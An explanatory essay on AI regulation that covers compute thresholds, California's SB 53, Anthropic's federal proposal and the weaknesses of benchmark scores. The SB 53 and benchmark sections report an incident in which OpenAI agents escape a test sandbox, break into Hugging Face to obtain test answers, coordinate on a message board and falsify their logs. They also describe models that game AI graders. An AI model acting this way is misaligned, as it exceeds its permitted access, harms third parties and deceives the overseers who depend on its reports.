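Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not rely on compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the argument to policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

Thresholds work in medicine and aviation because the quantity being measured has a well-understood relationship to the harm. Doctors know, for example, how low birth weight affects a baby's health. Hooker argues that training compute has no such relationship to the risk from AI. Developers can improve a model with little or no extra training compute by removing duplicates from its training text, giving it tools or teaching it to reason step by step. New designs, such as the transformer, have also brought large advances. In some experiments,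 models got worse at particular tasks as training compute increased.

Cohere's examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, and its own Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B. The figures ending in "B" are parameter counts in billions, so the examples are better evidence about model size than about training compute.

Hooker's other objections do not depend on these comparisons. Two equally capable models can pose different risks because of their training data, safeguards or where people use them. Developers and regulators also have no settled way to count operations. Cohere warns that developers may work to stay below a threshold instead of reducing risk, and that safety staff may spend their time on hypothetical dangers while models below the threshold cause harm. It suggests adding other measures, using thresholds that change over time, and defining more clearly which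 operations count.

### The defenders' replies in 2026

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that a first filter only has to select models for closer examination, not measure their risk. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways around the thresholds but still see this use for them. *Beyond Training* finds broad agreement in the literature that compute is useful for screening but not enough on its own.

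This answers Hooker's point that compute and risk are different things well, but only if the filter catches the models it exists to find. According to McCandlish, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, so it no longer works as the only filter for frontier models. The EU is less likely to miss such models because its threshold is lower, at 10^25, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Neither threshold was meant to catch the frauds Puri describes, which need other laws.

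Another reply is that lawmakers can update the compute threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. It also reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, which would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most Claude models released in 2026.

Lawmakers who want a training-compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability would have to keep lowering it, and they do not know how fast. Over two years, they would have to lower it by a factor of about 3.5 if algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, and by a factor of 100 if algorithms improve tenfold a year. A moderate reduction would still cover a manageable number of organisations. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 with one above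 10^24. But no update to a training threshold can account for the compute that people use after training.

The strongest reply is that total compute still limits who leads. At 2024 prices, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 140 training runs of 10^26 operations. Much of that money went to serving customers, but a company also needs a lot of compute for the experiments that make its final runs efficient. Rivals can copy some of the results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release by OpenAI, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to close the gap with the leaders.

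However, this reply is about companies, while legal thresholds apply to the number of operations used to train a single model. A rule based on the reply would have to add up a developer's compute across all its training runs and experiments. Such a rule would cover Anthropic whatever the size of its next model, but it would not cover a small team that distils a leading company's model, like the six people who made Orca.

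## California's threshold and the Hugging Face incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to each model and a revenue test to its developer. It took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and state officials said the law did not require a report. The main reason was the law's definition of a reportable incident, not the compute threshold.

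### Who the law covers

SB 53 applies to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. Such a model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention synthetic data or training a teacher model, and it does not count inference.

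A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The definition includes compute the developer intends to use, so the law can apply from the first day of a training run. It also refers to compute the developer itself uses, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably falls outside it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

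The revenue test was originally $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised it to answer the bill's opponents, and also removed from the bill foundation models below the compute threshold. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

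The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations that October, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were below the threshold, but US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models. If McCandlish's figures are right, most Claude models released in 2026 are also below the threshold.

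### What developers must do

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | A safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model |
| Report to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months |
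| Protect staff | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous internal channel for such reports |

A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In its framework, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses its own standards but must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

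The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million and required independent audits from 2030.

### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, only the legislature can change the definitions.

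The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute and revenue over test results. The department must also consider thresholds used elsewhere, and adopt a federal definition as far as it suits the law's purposes. If Congress chose 10^25, California's department would have strong reason to recommend the same number.

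The definition of a critical safety incident is not on the list of definitions to review, so the department could recommend a much lower compute threshold without changing which events developers have to report.

### What happened in July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the incident as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own.

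OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

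*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) summarises an investigation by two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision) found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

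The investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. The public therefore knows more about what the agents did than about when OpenAI should have stopped them. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

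### Why no report was due

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them depend on "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

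| Kind of incident | How the Hugging Face breach compares |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, which results in death or injury | The models attacked another company's systems, and there were no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The models' behaviour is on the list, but the reported harm was far too small |
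| A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, because agents falsified their logs |

The harm requirement rules out the first three. Legislators had narrowed the bill on this point. The Assembly committee's analysis lists an amendment that limited certain incidents to those "that actually result in harm" as one of the concessions to opponents.

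The fourth kind does not require any harm. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit deception, which is narrower than KQED's report that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so someone could argue that the falsified logs fell outside the exclusion. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report them only if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the definition gives no way of measuring. State officials did not treat the incident as reportable.

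### Which threshold the official meant

On 10 August, the state legislature's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow was referring to SB 53's criteria for which incidents developers must report, not to the law's better-known compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

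The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes "thresholds" to mean the level of danger that requires a report. If Bauer-Kahan instead meant compute, the remark conflicts with the estimates that a few models, including some from OpenAI, had already passed 10^26. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

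Lowering California's compute threshold to 10^25 would not have changed the outcome, because the incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, so if Wiener is right, the difference came from its other provisions.

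The duty to report also depends on training compute. It covers only incidents involving a developer's frontier models, so if every model in the attack had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would not have had to report even a death. Outsiders cannot easily check how much compute the models used, because OpenAI stopped publishing that figure with GPT-4.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of SB 1047. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state:

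- expand incident reporting
- set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them choose their own
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI that improves itself

The governor's announcement cites dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments, but it does not mention the 10^26 threshold. The recommendation to expand incident reporting fits the explanation that the harm requirement led to the missing report. The recommendation to set baseline standards for all AI companies would make the compute threshold less important. That is compatible with the view that 10^26 covers too few models, but it is not evidence that the threshold kept this incident from being reportable.

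The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats which companies to cover as a separate question.

The compute threshold matters more for other incidents. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations escaped Anthropic's control and injured somebody, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report the incident, even if the model were among the most capable in the world.

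### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, including behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

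This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, because it does not depend on death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. But for the state to learn what the monitoring finds, legislators would also have to change the definition of a reportable incident or create a separate duty to report the findings. OpenAI's proposal would not require changing the compute threshold.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request because policymakers are still not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, objected that monitoring staff and technology are expensive, so the rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they were extended to more companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity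 incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura still accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 compute threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would set a lower threshold of 10^25 but apply only to large developers, who would have to hire independent evaluators, publish a risk report at least every six months and maintain a security programme.

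The incident definition in Anthropic's proposal is close to California's. It drops the injury requirement for stolen parameters but keeps it for loss of control, along with almost the same wording about deception and evaluations. OpenAI would probably not have had to file an incident report about Hugging Face under this proposal either, despite the lower compute threshold. The risk reports might have revealed more, because they would have to cover any unreleased model that a company uses internally and that is substantially riskier than its public ones.

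In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded in a post, asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

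Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that smaller developers would find the costs harder to bear than well-funded ones, and puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. That figure is twice the largest training run known to Epoch AI in July. The comparison also leaves out leading models that used much less compute. McCandlish says some Claude models below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier.

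Anthropic maintains that the rules would not reach small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", referring to $500 million in annual revenue. The text of the June framework largely supports this. A developer is covered only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train.
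- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The table applies SB 53 and Anthropic's framework to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest model (operations) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |
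| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10^26 | $200 million | $800 million | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Established developer | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $900 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without customers | 5 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic's proposed framework would leave out the well-funded start-up, which SB 53 requires to report incidents. In this respect, it is easier on small companies than the existing California law. The framework would cover the laboratory without customers because a company can meet the threshold through research spending instead of revenue.

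The money tests would usually determine who is covered, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue can easily afford a run of 10^25 operations. Such a run cost about $7 million in 2024 and, at the recent rate of improvement in chips, would cost roughly $3 million now. The compute test would still exempt companies that earn a lot from AI but train only small models.

Sacks's "eventually" has some basis. The $500 million threshold would rise only with inflation, so more companies would meet it as the industry grows. A government agency would also review the criteria at least once a year. But each company that newly qualified would have at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and few people would call such a company small.

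However, Sacks was criticising the October bill, whose scope could differ from the June framework's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. This suggests that both conditions apply, but such a general statement does not establish what the bill's definitions cover.

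Safety advocates objected to the same bill for nearly the opposite reason. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this restriction could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill.

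## Benchmark scores

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers quote benchmark scores in almost every announcement of a new model. Top models eventually score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation, and researchers then write a harder one.

### From tasks to a single percentage

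Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, were standard in model announcements from the test's release in August 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the test works.

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. In 2023, researchers collected problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the change that fixed each one. Many of the tasks were unclear or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. The score therefore covers repairs to public Python projects, not the design of new software.

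Next, the tester chooses the setup, which is the tools, prompts and software around the model. The setup determines, for example, whether the model can run its code before submitting it. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its setup in February 2026 and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines. Its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with other testers' scores or with its own earlier ones.

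The model then receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. The tester decides how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Results vary between attempts. When OpenAI ran its o3 model on the test 64 times, o3 did not solve 138 of the tasks consistently.

A program grades the change with two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes and should still pass if the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

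Finally, the tester reports the share of tasks solved. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a difference of 30 tasks out of 500. If the tasks are a random sample of similar problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a gap of a point or two between models may be due to chance.

### How long the tests lasted

GLUE, one of the first widely used benchmarks for language models, tested, for example, whether a model could tell if one sentence followed from another. MMLU used exam questions. Later tests used questions that only specialists can answer, or had the model work as an agent. The table shows when top models reached a very high score or, for SWE-bench Verified, when OpenAI gave up on the test. The FrontierMath result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, and the results for the last two versions of ARC-AGI come from ARC Prize's *Results*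 page.

| Test | Tasks | Released | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Understanding sentences | 2018 | Above the human baseline in 2019 | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Puzzles with coloured grids | 2019 | 87.5% in December 2024 | 5 years |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 2020 | About 90% in 2024 | 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 2023 | Above 90% in 2025 | 2 years |
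| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | August 2024 | OpenAI withdrew support in February 2026 | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 92.5% in July 2026 | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 2025 | 98% in September 2026 | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | March 2026 | 99.95% in September 2026 | Under 6 months |

Since MMLU, each new kind of test has tended to last less time than the one before, and conclusions drawn from the tests can go out of date just as fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, noted that language models scored above 90% on many MMLU subjects but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concluded that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning were separate challenges. Four months later, the best models also scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

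### Faulty grading and contamination

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited the 138 tasks that o3 could not solve consistently, with at least six engineers examining each one, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the grading tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it chose a different name. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the description did not specify. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three problems, but its description covered only one of them. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

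The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole test. If they were all impossible, the highest score possible through skill alone would be 83.6%, only slightly above the leading score of 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The likely explanation is contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public code that AI developers also use for training.

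OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 could see the solution, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than its ID. This proves that the models had seen some of the test, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

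Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so nobody could tell whether the best model's score of 80.9% overstated or understated its skill. An error in either direction also affects safety work, because OpenAI tracks coding progress under its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination using the same search.

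### Choosing the best of many results

A developer can also inflate a score by taking a sound test many times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, gave developers this opportunity. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators then calculate a score for every model so that the scores fit the votes:

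chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points should win 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sara Hooker, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

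The highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one, even among identical models. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on LMArena's leaderboard. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. They do, but the argument depends on that noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

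The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

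New votes remove luck, but not the advantage of picking the version that Arena visitors really prefer. When the researchers entered two versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models between them, although the margins of error overlapped slightly. The version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one that people can use, though LMArena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. In April 2025, the Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version that Meta had customised to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It then added the published version as a separate entry.

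Requests and votes from the Arena are also useful for training, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena rejects this as evidence about its leaderboard because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and an AI model judges the answers. Scores on the two have correlated closely, but that may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

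LMArena also says that its rules have been public since March 2024 and allow every developer to test in private. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by limiting the number of private versions and publishing every score.

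### What the tests measure

A fair score on a clean test can still mislead if the test does not measure the ability in its name. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence and personality, and they call it a question of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell a real lead from chance.

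One example in the review is the AIME, a school mathematics competition. Students take it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a high score does not show how well a model handles large numbers. When two of the experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

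In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in test results by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should agree more closely with each other than with those from a test of knowledge. But for tests of capability, rankings often agreed about as well between different abilities as within one, so a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may largely reflect the same thing. This is one reason researchers can combine many benchmarks into a single index.

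Safety tests had the opposite problem, as tests meant to measure the same quality often ranked models quite differently. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of a new model's bias, so a company could seem to have reduced bias when it had only made the model better at reasoning.

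### ARC-AGI and the effect of the setup

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. Version 1 remained hard for years, even as pre-training runs grew. Then, in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of o3 had scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On version 2, which came out in March 2025, the released o3 scored 3%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats anything below 5% as noise. The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified reached 37.6% in December 2025.

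The test's designers think training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. They keep the official tasks secret, but a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of imitations. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test.

Version 3 consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and must find out what the controls do and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten had completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public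 games.

A model earns points for each level according to how few actions it needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)^2

The human figure is the number of actions taken by a slightly better than average player among those who finished the level. A model's score on a level is the square of the human figure divided by the model's own number of actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and the tester ends the run there to save money. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. Squaring makes progress look more sudden, since a model that improves from four times the human figure to twice the human figure goes from about 6% to 25%.

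When version 3 of ARC-AGI launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal setup because its trials had shown that a specialized one could greatly change the score. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the minimal setup and 97.1% with one built by outside researchers. In another game, it scored 0% with both. ARC Prize concluded that scores from specialized setups partly measure the ingenuity of the people who build the setups.

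In July, OpenAI objected that ARC-AGI-3's minimal setup lowered its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

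ARC Prize has since decided to report both. The table shows some of its September results for GPT-6 Astra, from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model thus scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games. OpenAI reported the higher score in its launch announcement. ARC Prize published the lower one the same day, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to it. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

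The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the adapted one is a better guide to what people can do with a model, because OpenAI's customers can use the same features. Progress was fast on either setup. On the standard one, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months. The larger rise, from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September, came partly from the change in setup and not only from the new model.

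On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not consider it proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize receives money from five AI companies and has an outside academic panel to audit its testing.

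### What scores revealed and what they left out

Benchmarks revealed skills that no measure of inputs could show. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 was an early public sign that models trained to reason could solve unfamiliar problems, which years of growth in training compute had not achieved. Scores also showed how quickly AI can gain a skill. By September 2026, people were no longer ahead of AI at learning new games, though in March someone looking only at ARC-AGI-3 could reasonably have expected that lead to last for years.

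An average score doesn't show how reliable a model is. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified could come from a model that always solves the same 400 of the 500 tasks, or from one that solves each task four times out of five. A company could safely give the first model the kinds of work it always gets right, but would have to check everything the second one did.

A percentage score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game if it played each one once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The higher score on the adapted setup cost less, about $19,000.

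A benchmark score also doesn't show what people will do with a model. A model that is good at repairing software may also be good at finding flaws to exploit.

A model's conduct outside the test is even harder to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. A program that checks only answers would have counted the stolen ones as correct. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures whether a model will exceed its instructions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This result is encouraging, but it is also a benchmark score, and a model may act differently in situations the test does not cover. Mowshowitz found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and is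 very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

### Why few laws rely on a score

The EU's AI Act mentions benchmark results only among its criteria for designating a model, and the American laws use compute and money instead. One reason is that some duties start before training, when a model has no scores yet.

To see the other difficulties, suppose that in March 2026 a legislature had imposed safety duties on every model that scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. The law would have covered GPT-6 Astra on the adapted setup, but on the standard setup only at high reasoning effort or above. It would therefore have needed to specify the setup, the reasoning effort and the spending limit, and somebody would have had to revise these as products changed. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on ARC Prize's main list, so the test could no longer have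 identified the most advanced among them. The law would also have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, even though that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers currently want high scores, and testers have to guard against inflated ones. If such a law attached legal duties to high scores, developers would have reason to test with weak settings or train the model to do badly on the test.

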